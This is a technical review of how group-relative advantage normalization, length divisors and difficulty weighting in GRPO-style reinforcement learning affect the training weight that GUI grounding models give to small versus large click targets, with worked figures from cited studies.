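*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes several alternatives to dividing by each response's own length. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. MAGIC, a training recipe for long reasoning, divides by the total number in the batch, excluding silent groups. Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, has no length-dependent divisor. In their code, they replace the response length with a constant, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

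The table compares the weight of a single token before multiplying by the advantage.

| Divisor | Token in a 40-token response, relative to one in a 120-token response to the same prompt | Token in a prompt with 40-token responses, relative to one in a prompt with 120-token responses | Effect on the size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (GRPO) | 3 | 3 | Does not scale up with response length |
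| Tokens in the group (DAPO) | 1 | 3 | Does not scale up with the group's total length |
| Tokens in the batch (MAGIC) | 1 | 1 | Longer prompts take a larger share of a batch average |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | Scales with the number of tokens and with the chosen constant |

Averaging over the group corrects the length bias between answers to one prompt but not the bias between prompts, which is the one that could put small targets at a disadvantage. Averaging over the batch or dividing by a constant corrects both.

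The constant also rescales the whole gradient. With 40-token responses and a constant of 1,024, the gradient is about 26 times smaller than under per-response averaging. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and change only the gradient's size. AdamW compensates for most of this rescaling, as it does without the division by $\sigma$, but a limit on the gradient's size chosen for the old scale may no longer have any effect. With a constant divisor, the gradient also tends to grow if responses lengthen during training.

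Weighting every token equally gives misses more total weight than hits when the misses are longer. In a group with two 40-token hits and six 120-token misses, the misses carry three times as much total weight. Huang and colleagues regard this as a bias of its own, while Liu and colleagues call the constant divisor unbiased, because they have different ideas of what is neutral. The gradient of the expected reward uses the sum over all of a rollout's tokens, so estimating it correctly means giving long rollouts more weight. Huang and colleagues want hits and misses to balance in each update, which may be steadier even if the gradient estimate is less faithful. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier.

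Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over all tokens of the hits and, separately, all tokens of the misses, then weights each average by its number of responses. The 40-token and 120-token misses from the opening example would then have equal per-token penalties, and long misses could not outweigh the hits. The bias between prompts remains, because each average still divides by the prompt's own token count.

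They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, keeping everything else the same. The figures below are average accuracies on six mathematics and coding benchmarks after training on Polaris, one of the two sets.

| Model | Per-response averaging | Averaging over all tokens in the group | Separate averages for hits and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
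| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Token averaging beat GRPO's per-response averaging on the larger model but lost to it on the smaller one. Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to response length. The larger model's responses varied more in length, which hurts per-response averaging, while the smaller model had a wider length gap between correct and incorrect answers, which hurts token averaging. The separate averages had the best final accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and data, mostly by small margins. These models could write up to 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, so the differences are probably smaller for a grounding model that writes about a hundred.

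Zhou and colleagues tested this directly for grounding by replacing the response length with a constant. Accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 82.3% to 83.2%, or about 11 more correct clicks out of 1,272. The gains were mainly on icons, where accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.7% on desktop and from 68.4% to 71.9% on the web. Accuracy fell slightly on mobile icons and desktop text. The overall difference is small for a trial with only 900 training examples, and is compatible with either a modest benefit or none.

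### Reasoning before the click

Zhou and colleagues used a prompt template that has the model output the bounding box directly, without reasoning first. Responses are then nearly equal in length, so dividing by length barely distorts the update, and training takes less compute. Accuracy may fall, though, if reasoning helps the model find the target.

For plain descriptions of an element, most of the evidence suggests that longer reasoning does not improve accuracy. *GUI-Libra* (2026) again finds that accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 falls as responses get longer. It also fine-tunes the same 3-billion-parameter model separately on full reasoning traces, on the same data with the reasoning removed, and on grounding alone. Training on the long traces caused a substantial drop in accuracy. Because this experiment deliberately varied the reasoning, it is better evidence than the earlier correlations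 that length itself reduces accuracy, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

Whether reasoning helps can depend on how hard the instructions are. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) includes relational instructions, which identify a target by its position relative to another element. Reasoning helped two of the three models tested on these instructions, although it could mislead models on direct ones. The third model did worse with reasoning in every condition. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) also reports mixed results, which depended on which parts of the model were updated during training.

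The content of the reasoning may matter as much as its length. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* accepts that general reasoning often degrades grounding, but describes training models to restate the instruction from different perspectives before answering. It reports that this improves grounding and makes reinforcement learning more stable, because the rollouts are more varied. If so, removing all reasoning would remove a useful source of variety in the attempts on hard prompts.

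Some reasoning is also worth keeping because it helps an agent decide what to do next. *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models without reasoning were slightly better at grounding but considerably worse at other actions, while elaborate reasoning more than doubled training time. The method therefore encourages short reasoning only on grounding examples and leaves its length free elsewhere. A successful click on a grounding example earns extra reward if the reasoning length falls within an ideal range, and this extra reward declines smoothly to zero outside that range.

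A length reward controls length directly, but it is graded, so when all eight clicks hit a large button, dividing by $\sigma$ can magnify small differences in reasoning length. A length reward is therefore safer with the mean-only advantage, or with a length range wide enough that most successful answers get the same reward.

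## Following the effect from target size to training weight

Target size affects training through the success rate $p$, because small targets are easier to miss, although size itself does not appear in the GRPO formula. A simple model of clicking illustrates how a target's size in pixels affects the size of the update. The model's numbers do not come from a real system.

### From pixels to hits

Suppose a grounding model's clicks scatter around the target's centre as a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels in each direction. A click hits a 12×12-pixel icon if it lands within 6 pixels of the centre both horizontally and vertically. Six pixels is 0.3 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls that close to its mean 23.6% of the time. The two directions are independent, so the icon's hit probability is 0.236², or about 0.06. For a target $w$ pixels wide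 and $h$ pixels high, and clicks with a spread of $s$ pixels, the general formula is

$$
p=\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2s}\right)-1\right]\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{2s}\right)-1\right]
$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value lies below $z$. This gives about 0.20 for a 24×24 icon and 0.87 for a 200×60 button.

The bell-curve assumption has some support. *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that zooms in when a model seems unsure, cites evidence that the likelihoods of coordinates near a predicted point follow a normal distribution. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same curve to build a confidence score for clicks. Neither paper implies that the scatter is centred on the target, which is the weakest assumption.

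### From hits to updates

A group is silent if its $G$ rollouts all hit, which has probability $p^G$, or all miss, which has probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$
P(\text{silent group})=p^G+(1-p)^G
$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that every click earns the same reward, leaving the group with no training signal, is 63% for the 12-pixel icon, 16% for the 24-pixel icon and 32% for the button. When this happens, it is usually because every click missed for the icons and because every click hit for the button.

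The groups that are not silent also differ in how much they move the model. The update is the contrast between hits and misses multiplied by $\sigma$ under GRPO, or by $\sigma^2$ with the mean-only advantage. Bay and Yearick give the average of the GRPO factor over every possible number of hits:

$$
\mathbb{E}[\sigma]=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}
$$

For the mean-only advantage, the average is $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$. The table compares these averages with those at $p=0.5$, assuming that every prompt has the same contrast.

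| Target | Hit probability | Silent groups (G = 8) | Expected GRPO update, relative to p = 0.5 | Expected mean-only update, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12 icon | 0.06 | 63% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 24×24 icon | 0.20 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 200×60 button | 0.87 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Silent groups cause most of the small icon's disadvantage. Only 37% of its groups contain a hit, compared with over 99% at $p=0.5$, and this alone would cut its weight to 0.37. The groups that contain a hit usually contain just one. On average, their updates are 75% as large as those at $p=0.5$ under GRPO, and 57% as large with the mean-only advantage. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore raises the icon's weight slightly, from 0.21 to 0.28, but has no effect on silent groups.

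The assumption of equal contrast may overstate the icon's weight. Suppose that training can only narrow the scatter, and that all prompts share the same spread $s$. The formula for $p$ then shows how fast each hit probability rises as $s$ shrinks. Under GRPO, the 12-pixel icon's expected update is 0.21 times that of a 42-pixel square, which has a hit probability of 0.5. With the mean-only advantage, it is 0.16 times as large. Both ratios are lower than in the table because a slightly narrower scatter brings few extra clicks into so small a box.

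However, a low weight also does less harm in this version. The model learns to click more precisely from its misses on large buttons, and this precision helps it hit icons too. The imbalance matters most for skills the model cannot learn from large targets, such as recognising an unlabelled icon.

### What the mix of targets adds

Dividing by $\sigma$ increases the relative weight of lopsided groups, whether their targets are small or large. A 200-by-76-pixel button has a hit probability of about 0.94, so the model misses it about as often as it hits the 12-pixel icon. Both prompts gain about a third in relative weight. If a data set contains nine such buttons for every tiny icon, most of the extra weight goes to the buttons.

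The mix of targets can matter much more than the choice of advantage. Suppose 90% of the prompts show the 200×60 button and 10% show the 12-pixel icon. The icons then account for 5.2% of the total expected update under GRPO and 4.8% with the mean-only advantage. With equal numbers of buttons and icons, the icons' share is 33% under GRPO and 31% with the mean-only advantage.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *GUI-C²* that easy samples tend to dominate the gradients. In this model, moderately easy targets do so when there are many of them, even without dividing by $\sigma$. Targets that the policy always hits, such as a 400×200-pixel panel, do not, because their groups contribute no gradient.

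The balance also shifts during training. If the scatter narrows from 20 to 10 pixels, the 200×60 button's groups provide no learning signal 98% of the time. The 12-pixel icon's hit probability rises to 0.20 and its GRPO weight to 0.73. Small targets can therefore gain weight without any correction if training lasts long enough for the model to reliably hit the large ones.

The simulation by Bay and Yearick also shows how differences in weight add up over time. After 150 training steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 with the mean-only advantage. Part of this gap may come from step size, because dropping the division shrinks every update. The simulation also leaves out how training on one prompt would improve results on others in a real network.

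Filtering the data before training can also disadvantage small targets. Zhou et al. and Li et al. both had the untrained model attempt each example eight times and kept only examples with mixed results. A prompt's chance of passing this filter equals one minus its silent-group probability. That chance is 37% for the 12-pixel icon, 84% for the 24-pixel icon and 68% for the button. If the unfiltered data contain equal numbers of all three, filtering cuts the 12-pixel icon's share of the expected GRPO update from 18% to 9%.

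This calculation overstates the loss because it assigns the same hit probability to every icon of a given size. In practice, many of the discarded prompts would never have produced a hit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter ignores the value of examples with eight failures and neglects the balance between classes.

### When the model aims at the wrong element

The click-scatter model assumes that the grounding model has found the right element and misses only because its clicks are imprecise. In *BAMI*, which presents a method for correcting grounding errors without further training, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 mistakes that TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro. They hid random parts of each screenshot, ran the model 300 times and mapped where its predictions fell.

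| Kind of error | Share of the 50 mistakes |
|---|---|
| Similar region or misleading meaning | 54% |
| Right target, but a systematic offset | 20% |
| Target not recognised | 14% |
| Unclassified | 12% |

With only 50 mistakes these shares are rough. The 95% interval for the offset errors runs from about 11% to 33%.

The offset errors do not quite fit the scatter model either, because the clicks miss in a consistent direction. If the scatter is centred 40 pixels to the right of the 24-pixel icon, the hit probability falls from 0.20 to 0.03 and 76% of groups are silent. With the same offset, the 200×60 button still has a hit probability of 0.87. A consistent offset can therefore increase the disadvantage of small targets.

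Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models learn to write coordinates. If the correct value is 789, then 189 has one wrong digit and 801 has three, although 189 is 600 pixels away and 801 only 12. Supervised training scores the digits as text and ignores that distance. The resulting errors can include long jumps across the screen, which a normal distribution with a spread of 20 pixels would almost never produce.

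SeeClick's near misses and OS-Atlas-7B's gains from cropping suggest that imprecision plays a larger role. But those models were weaker, and cropping removes competing elements as well as enlarging the target. In BAMI, repeated cropping raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy from 51.9% to 55.2%, and letting a second model choose between candidate elements raised it to 54.3%. Using both raised it to 57.8%. The gains from the two corrections are closer in size than one would expect from the error counts.

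The important difference for training is that a wrong choice of element tends to repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that boxes sampled at random for the same prompt overlapped almost completely. They attribute this to the most likely token scoring far above the second most likely one. If all eight rollouts choose the same wrong toolbar icon, the group provides no training signal, however large the target is.

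Results from Tang and colleagues depart far from the scatter model. UI-Venus-7B, a grounding model trained with reinforcement learning, hit 22.9% of ScreenSpot-Pro's icons with one attempt at each. If every icon had a hit probability of 0.229, the model would hit 87.5% of them at least once in eight attempts. It actually hit 29.6%, missing about 70% of the icons on all eight attempts.

The formula for silent groups still holds for each prompt, but applying it to an average success rate gives misleading results. Suppose half of the prompts have $p=0$ and the other half have $p=0.4$. The formula gives 17% silent groups for the average of 0.2, but the true share is 51%. UI-Venus-7B had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which can make a model's answers more consistent, so a model's answers may vary more at the start of that training.

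Repeated sampling can help distinguish the two kinds of error. *SafeGround* (2026) samples many clicks for one instruction, groups them into regions, and measures ambiguity between competing targets separately from overall dispersion. Li and colleagues similarly treat widely dispersed clicks as a sign of distracting elements. Both approaches can fail when a model makes the same wrong choice every time, because the samples then look like those of a confident, correct model. Comparing the clicks with the labelled box reveals the mistake, and hiding parts of the screenshot, as Zhang and colleagues did, can reveal the competing targets.

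### How well size measures difficulty

Zhou and colleagues use relative box size as a stand-in for difficulty. It is the box's width plus height divided by the image's width plus height. This measure is easy to compute because it needs only the label, but it ignores shape. On a 3840×2160 screen, a text link 200 pixels wide and 12 high has a relative box size of 3.5%. The table compares this link with two squares in the click-scatter model, again with a spread of 20 pixels.

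| Target | In common with the link | Hit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200×12 link | | 0.24 |
| 49×49 square | Same area | 0.61 |
| 106×106 square | Same relative box size | 0.98 |

The link is hard to hit because of its small height, which neither measure captures. Li and colleagues noticed the same problem with long, thin text targets and added the length of the shorter side to their difficulty score. The two size measures still make up only 25% of that score, while the failure rate over eight clicks makes up 40%.

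Difficulty also depends on the instruction. UI-Vision, a benchmark covering 83 desktop applications, has separate categories for basic, functional and spatial instructions. Tang and colleagues report that UI-Venus-7B hit 33.3% of the basic targets but only 11.4% of the spatial ones. Box size is the same for "click Save" and "click the icon to the left of Save" when both refer to the same element, so it doesn't reflect the difference between the instructions.

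The labelled box can also be smaller than the area where a click would work. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) count a click as correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the labelled element. They judged 360 ScreenSpot-v2 cases in which models had clicked outside the box. Excluding unclear cases, 6.4% of the clicks would have worked, and the rate on web pages was 14.4%. Some of these working clicks landed on a duplicate link, and others landed on the correct button where the box covered only its icon.

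These false misses can distort a prompt's weight. If a model alternates between clicking two identical links and the box covers only one, its success rate is about 0.5, so the prompt gets the maximum weight even though the model has nothing left to learn from it. But the problem seems minor for training. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded equivalent clicks while training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, they found no stable improvement over the ordinary hit reward across three seeds and four test sets.

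### Small targets on shrunken screenshots

Vision-language models can process a limited number of pixels at once, so the software around them often shrinks a large screenshot first. If a 3840×2160 screenshot is reduced to 1920×1080, a 12-pixel-wide icon becomes 6 pixels wide and keeps a quarter of its pixels. Fine details, such as the lines of a grid symbol, may blur together, and the model cannot recover them by writing more precise coordinates.

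To roughly estimate the effect on training with the click-scatter model, suppose the clicks still have a spread of 20 pixels, but now in the smaller image. That spread corresponds to 40 pixels on the original screen.

| Target at its original size | Hit probability, full size → half size | Silent groups, full size → half size | Relative GRPO update, full size → half size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12 icon | 0.06 → 0.01 | 63% → 89% | 0.28 → 0.08 |
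| 200×60 button | 0.87 → 0.54 | 32% → 1% | 0.56 → 0.99 |

Both targets become harder to hit, but their weights move in opposite directions. The icon contributes almost nothing to training, while the button becomes a medium-difficulty prompt with nearly the maximum weight. Dividing by $\sigma$ does little to raise the icon's weight, which is 0.08 with the division and would be 0.06 if only the mean were subtracted.

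Tang and colleagues argue that further training brings diminishing returns once a target is too small for the model to make out. Their results suggest that resolution limits accuracy on some icons. UI-Venus-7B hit 22.8% of icons in software-development programs when given one attempt, and 32.4% when given eight attempts and credited if any succeeded. UI-Zoomer, which crops and enlarges part of the screenshot in uncertain cases, hit 37.2% with its single final click. It therefore hit some icons that all eight attempts on the full screenshot had missed.

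Cropping can also remove useful context. On ScreenSpot-v2, where targets are larger, Tang and colleagues found that an older method that zooms in on every screenshot lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2%.

Relative box size does not change when a screenshot shrinks, because the target and the image shrink together. To check whether a model can see its training targets, developers should therefore measure the targets' width and height in pixels after resizing.

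## Choosing whether to divide by the standard deviation

After subtracting the group mean from each reward, a developer has three options. GRPO divides the result by the group's own standard deviation, $\sigma$, while Dr. GRPO does not divide. The third option is to divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch, meaning all the groups that contribute to an update.

| Divide by | Quantity that training increases (hit rewards, large groups) | Update from one hit in eight, relative to four | Main argument for it |
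|---|---|---|---|
| Group's σ | Average of 2 arcsin √p | 0.66 | More weight on rarely hit targets |
| Nothing | Average success rate | 0.44 | Matches the score that benchmarks report |
| Batch's standard deviation | Average success rate, with a varying step size | 0.44 | Adapts to the reward's scale but keeps differences between prompts |

The mean-only advantage has the simplest justification because it optimizes average success rate, which ScreenSpot-Pro reports. A developer who cares most about small targets may still prefer GRPO's objective, which gives extra weight to gains on targets the model rarely hits, but also to gains on those it almost always hits. Prompts of medium difficulty get less weight. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation lowers the share of the update contributed by Big-Math problems with success rates between 40% and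 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the relative sizes of reward differences. In the earlier example, four clicks on a large panel get nearly equal graded rewards, and two of four clicks on a small icon hit. If these two groups are the whole batch, the mean-only advantages have a standard deviation of 0.354. Dividing by it gives the icon's clicks advantages of ±1.41 and the panel's clicks at most ±0.04, whereas GRPO would give the two groups equal weight.

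But the batch's standard deviation changes during training. With hit rewards, it falls from 0.5 to 0.22 as the overall hit rate rises from 50% to 95%, and dividing by 0.22 instead of 0.5 makes the advantages more than twice as large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that batch statistics are noisy when minibatches are small. A prompt's weight then depends partly on which other prompts share its minibatch.

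### A simulation that favours dividing

The strongest result in favor of dividing by $\sigma$ with hit rewards comes from a simulation by Bay and Yearick. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation used 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, and each prompt's only adjustable parameter was its log-odds of success.

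Much of this gap could come from step size. In this one-parameter model, the average update raises a prompt's success rate from 5% to 50% about 2.5 times faster with the division than without it, at the same learning rate. With learning rates chosen so that both methods take equal steps at $p=0.5$, the division is only about 1.2 times faster. The simulation applied the sampled gradients directly, but an optimizer such as AdamW would remove most of the difference in overall scale.

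The simulation also treats prompts as independent, but in a real network they share parameters, so giving a hard prompt more weight may help or harm performance on the others. It measures success only on the training prompts, so it cannot show whether the gains would carry over to new screens.

### Training runs on mathematics

Dr. GRPO's main benefit over GRPO in the comparison described earlier was shorter wrong answers. On accuracy, Liu and colleagues claim only that it maintains reasoning performance.

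Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the best of three similar models from other teams. It solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. These results don't show the effect of dropping $\sigma$ alone, because Dr. GRPO also removes the length divisor and the other teams used different training recipes.

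A small experiment by Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, comes closer. One of its variants replaces the length divisor with a constant but keeps $\sigma$, and another also drops $\sigma$. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps, with groups of eight and two seeds per variant. The variant without $\sigma$ had the best average of the four, scoring 52.9% and 54.4% on its two seeds. But the four averages spanned only 4 points, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Hou notes that theory predicts this ordering, but two seeds are too few to confirm it.

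Hou also argues that dividing by $\sigma$ protects training from random scoring errors. If a scorer flips 10% of its verdicts, the expected gap between right and wrong answers shrinks to 80% of its original size, and Hou writes that the division cancels this exactly. This seems wrong because the flipped rewards are still zeros and ones, so $\sigma$ does not shrink with the gap. For a prompt with $p=0.1$, the flips raise the observed success rate to 0.18, which increases $\sigma$. In a large group, GRPO's update then falls to 62% of its original size, while the mean-only update falls to 80%. Hou's models kept about 91% and 106% of the normal gain at this error rate, but averaging over many samples is a more likely explanation than the division.

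Results for larger models are mixed. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, compares normalizing within each group, within each minibatch and not at all. It finds no significant difference in test performance or in how fast responses got longer. Mistral chose minibatch normalization because of concern about difficulty bias.

A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), found in *Part I* that models were clearly more accurate when trained with the batch's standard deviation than with the group's. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models on easy and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per batch and eight answers to each. All runs subtracted the group mean before dividing by one of the two standard deviations. They attribute the improvement to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates, but the change in the prompts' relative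 weights could also have contributed.

In a second experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dropping the standard deviation helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones. They link this to difficulty bias, but the run they compared against used the batch's standard deviation, which gives every prompt in a batch the same divisor. Step size explains their result better. As the model masters the easy problems, the rewards become nearly uniform, so the divisor shrinks and every update grows.

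### Training runs with graded and mixed rewards

The case for dropping $\sigma$ is stronger with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compares two versions of the advantage on open-ended text tasks, where a judge model contributes to a graded score. One version divides by $\sigma$. The other multiplies the mean-only advantage by 6, which keeps the advantages at a similar overall size and makes the comparison fairer than if the updates also shrank. The version without $\sigma$ improved faster and reached higher peak rewards. However, the paper presents the test as a diagnostic, and the improvement is in the training reward, not in an independent test score.

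Wei and colleagues found that dividing by $\sigma$ usually made almost no difference in simulated control tasks, which also have graded returns. Mean scores with and without the division were within 0.003 of each other at every batch size, except in one version of a pendulum task, where scores were lower with the division.

Their measurements suggest that a grounding team could check the spread of group standard deviations in its own logs. In two settings where the choice did not matter, the 95th percentile was at most about three times the 5th, so dividing by $\sigma$ rescaled most groups by similar factors. If the ratio is much larger in a grounding run with graded rewards, the choice is likely to matter more.

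Rewards with several parts can make dropping $\sigma$ risky. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes normalizing each reward separately, tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model on calling software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. These are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
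| GRPO without σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by $\sigma$, the model reached a higher correctness reward in training than with ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format. The format reward may have been too weak without the division, which magnifies it in groups whose answers are all equally correct. Dividing by $\sigma$ can also magnify trivial distances between good clicks, but here it helps the model learn the format.

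### Undervalued hits on hard prompts

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate problem when training discards groups that produce no signal. Suppose a model hits an icon 5% of the time. Only 34% of its groups of eight attempts produce any signal, and the average hit rate in those groups is 15%, about three times the true rate, so the icon looks easier than it is.

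This distorts the advantages. A hit should have a mean-only advantage of 0.95 relative to the true success rate, but it gets 0.83 on average. A miss in one of the remaining groups gets about −0.15 instead of −0.05. For easy prompts the problem is reversed, and misses receive too small a penalty.

Dividing by $\sigma$ does not correct the error, because $\sigma$ comes from the same unrepresentative group. With the true success rate and its standard deviation, a hit on this icon would have an advantage of 4.36. GRPO gives it 2.35 on average, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. The shortfall is 46%, compared with 13% without the division. Yang and colleagues prove the direction of this error for hits only when $p$ is below $1/G$ or above $(G-1)/G$.

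The consequences for training may be smaller than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is an unbiased estimate before any groups are discarded. The remaining groups penalize misses too heavily and the silent groups don't penalize them at all, but the mean-only update, averaged over both, still follows the gradient of the success rate. Replacing silent groups with groups from newly drawn prompts scales every prompt's average contribution by the same factor. Discarding silent groups therefore doesn't by itself move mean-only training away from hard prompts.

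To correct difficulty bias, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) compares each group's hit rate with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. If the group's rate is lower, the method gives hits more weight and misses less, and if it is higher, it does the opposite. It multiplies each advantage by a constant times $e^{d}$ to increase its weight or $e^{-d}$ to reduce it, where $d$ is the gap between the two rates. Suppose the running estimate is 0.5, one of eight clicks hits and the constant is 1. The gap is 0.375, so the hit's GRPO advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.85 and each miss's penalty shrinks from 0.38 to 0.26.

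HA-DW improved average scores for all three models tested with GRPO:

| Model | Mathematics, GRPO → with HA-DW | Coding, GRPO → with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% → 48.7% | 64.2% → 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% → 52.5% | 72.2% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% → 27.1% | 46.0% → 48.4% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.4% on the hardest problems and performed similarly on easier ones. With a fixed threshold instead of the running estimate, the model's mathematics average still rose to between 47.8% and 48.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on tracking the model's history. These results support giving rare successes more weight, at least in mathematics and coding. They don't show that the gains come from correcting an estimation error, since deliberately favoring hard prompts could have the same effect.

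### A choice for each type of reward

None of the grounding studies discussed so far varies only the division by $\sigma$. *GUI-C²*, for example, uses the mean-only advantage but also weights prompts by difficulty. Any recommendation for grounding therefore has to rely on the formulas and on experiments with other tasks.

With hit rewards and groups of eight or sixteen, it is reasonable either to divide by the standard deviation or not to. If small targets are the priority, dividing is a sensible default because it gives rarely hit targets somewhat more weight relative to targets of medium difficulty. It also gives more weight to buttons the model almost always hits, so a data set full of them needs rebalancing with or without the division. The choice matters more in larger groups. With 64 rollouts, the division multiplies the update from a group with one hit by four relative to an evenly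 split group, compared with 1.5 in groups of eight.

A developer who drops the division should also multiply the advantages by a constant, about two to three for hit rewards in groups of eight. This roughly preserves the balance between the advantages and the drift penalty, and makes a comparison with GRPO fairer.

For graded rewards, using the mean-only advantage or dividing by the batch's standard deviation is the safer default, because both keep trivial differences small. The exception is a reward whose small differences are informative, such as those showing which of several misses came closest to a tiny icon. A developer can keep that information by giving every click inside the box the same reward and letting the reward fall with distance only outside it. When every click in a group hits, all the advantages are then zero, so dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ can no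 longer magnify differences between equally good clicks. It can still magnify differences between clicks that are all far from the target, so the reward should also be flat beyond some distance.

With mixed rewards, dividing the total by its standard deviation can make a minor part too strong in some groups, while not dividing can leave that part too weak for the model to learn from. If the model already follows the answer format reliably, the format reward cancels out and the advice for hit rewards applies. Otherwise, the developer can first teach the format by supervised fine-tuning, or normalize each reward separately as in *GDPO*. Separate normalization suits a format reward, but it would still magnify trivial differences in a closeness reward that also varies inside the box, so that reward should keep a fixed scale.

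## Giving harder prompts a larger weight

With hit rewards, a prompt that the model hits once in eight attempts has the same $\sigma$ as one that it hits seven times, so none of the divisors in the previous section can favour the hard prompt over the easy one. A difficulty weight can do this because it multiplies each prompt's loss by a factor that is larger for prompts that are harder by some measure.

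With fixed weights, hit rewards and the mean-only advantage, training increases a weighted average of the prompts' success rates. If an icon has a weight of 1.5 and a panel has 0.5, one extra percentage point of success on the icon counts as much as three on the panel. When training also divides the advantage by $\sigma$, the same weights apply to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$.

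### Weighting by target size

Zhou and colleagues base the weight in GUI-G1 on relative box size, $\lambda$. They take the inverse of each target's $\lambda$, rescale the results so that the smallest in the data set becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and add 0.5:

$$
w_q=0.5+\frac{1/\lambda_q-\min_i(1/\lambda_i)}{\max_i(1/\lambda_i)-\min_i(1/\lambda_i)}
$$

Here $q$ is the prompt being weighted and $i$ runs over all prompts in the data set. The prompt with the largest target gets a weight of 0.5, and the one with the smallest gets 1.5.

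Suppose all the screenshots are 3840×2160 pixels, so that each target's $\lambda$ is the sum of its width and height, divided by 6,000. The largest target is a 1200×600 panel and the smallest is a 12×12 icon. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding one mislabelled box of 3×3 pixels to the data.

| Target | λ | 1/λ | Weight | Weight with the 3×3 box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12×12 icon | 0.0040 | 250 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
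| 24×24 icon | 0.0080 | 125 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 200×60 button | 0.0433 | 23.1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1200×600 panel | 0.3000 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3×3 box (wrong label) | 0.0010 | 1,000 | – | 1.50 |

The inverse makes the weight fall quickly as targets get larger. The 24-pixel icon is still tiny, but its weight has already dropped through half of the available range, and the weight of an ordinary button is close to the minimum.

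These weights are strong enough to change which target gets the larger expected update. In the earlier click-scatter model, with groups of eight, the 12-pixel icon's expected GRPO update is half that of the 200×60 button. The weights raise it to about 1.3 times the button's. Dividing by $\sigma$ has a much smaller effect, raising the icon's update from 0.45 to 0.50 times the button's. If 90% of the prompts show the button and 10% show the icon, the weights raise the icon's share of the total update from 5% to 12%.

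One bad label, the 3×3 box, undoes much of this by stretching the scale. The 12-pixel icon's weight falls by half, while the button's hardly changes. The icon's expected update drops back to about 0.7 times the button's, even though neither the icon nor the model has changed.

The weight is also flawed because box size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The 200×12 text link from earlier gets a weight of 0.60, the same as the 106×106 square that the model almost never misses. The 24-pixel icon, which is about as hard to hit as the link, gets 0.99.

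### Two meanings of "difficulty bias"

Zhou and colleagues use the term "difficulty bias" in two senses. When they analyse the GRPO formula, they cite the finding by Liu and colleagues that dividing by $\sigma$ weights samples unequally, which can make training concentrate too much on harder or easier ones. In their introduction, however, it means that GRPO weights all samples equally and so learns too little from the hard ones.

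Their remedy addresses the second. They still divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, and they multiply the whole GRPO objective by $w_q$. Their results after "mitigating" difficulty bias therefore reflect an added weight for small targets and, going by the stated formula, the distortion from $\sigma$ is still in place. Their experiment is not evidence for or against dropping the division.

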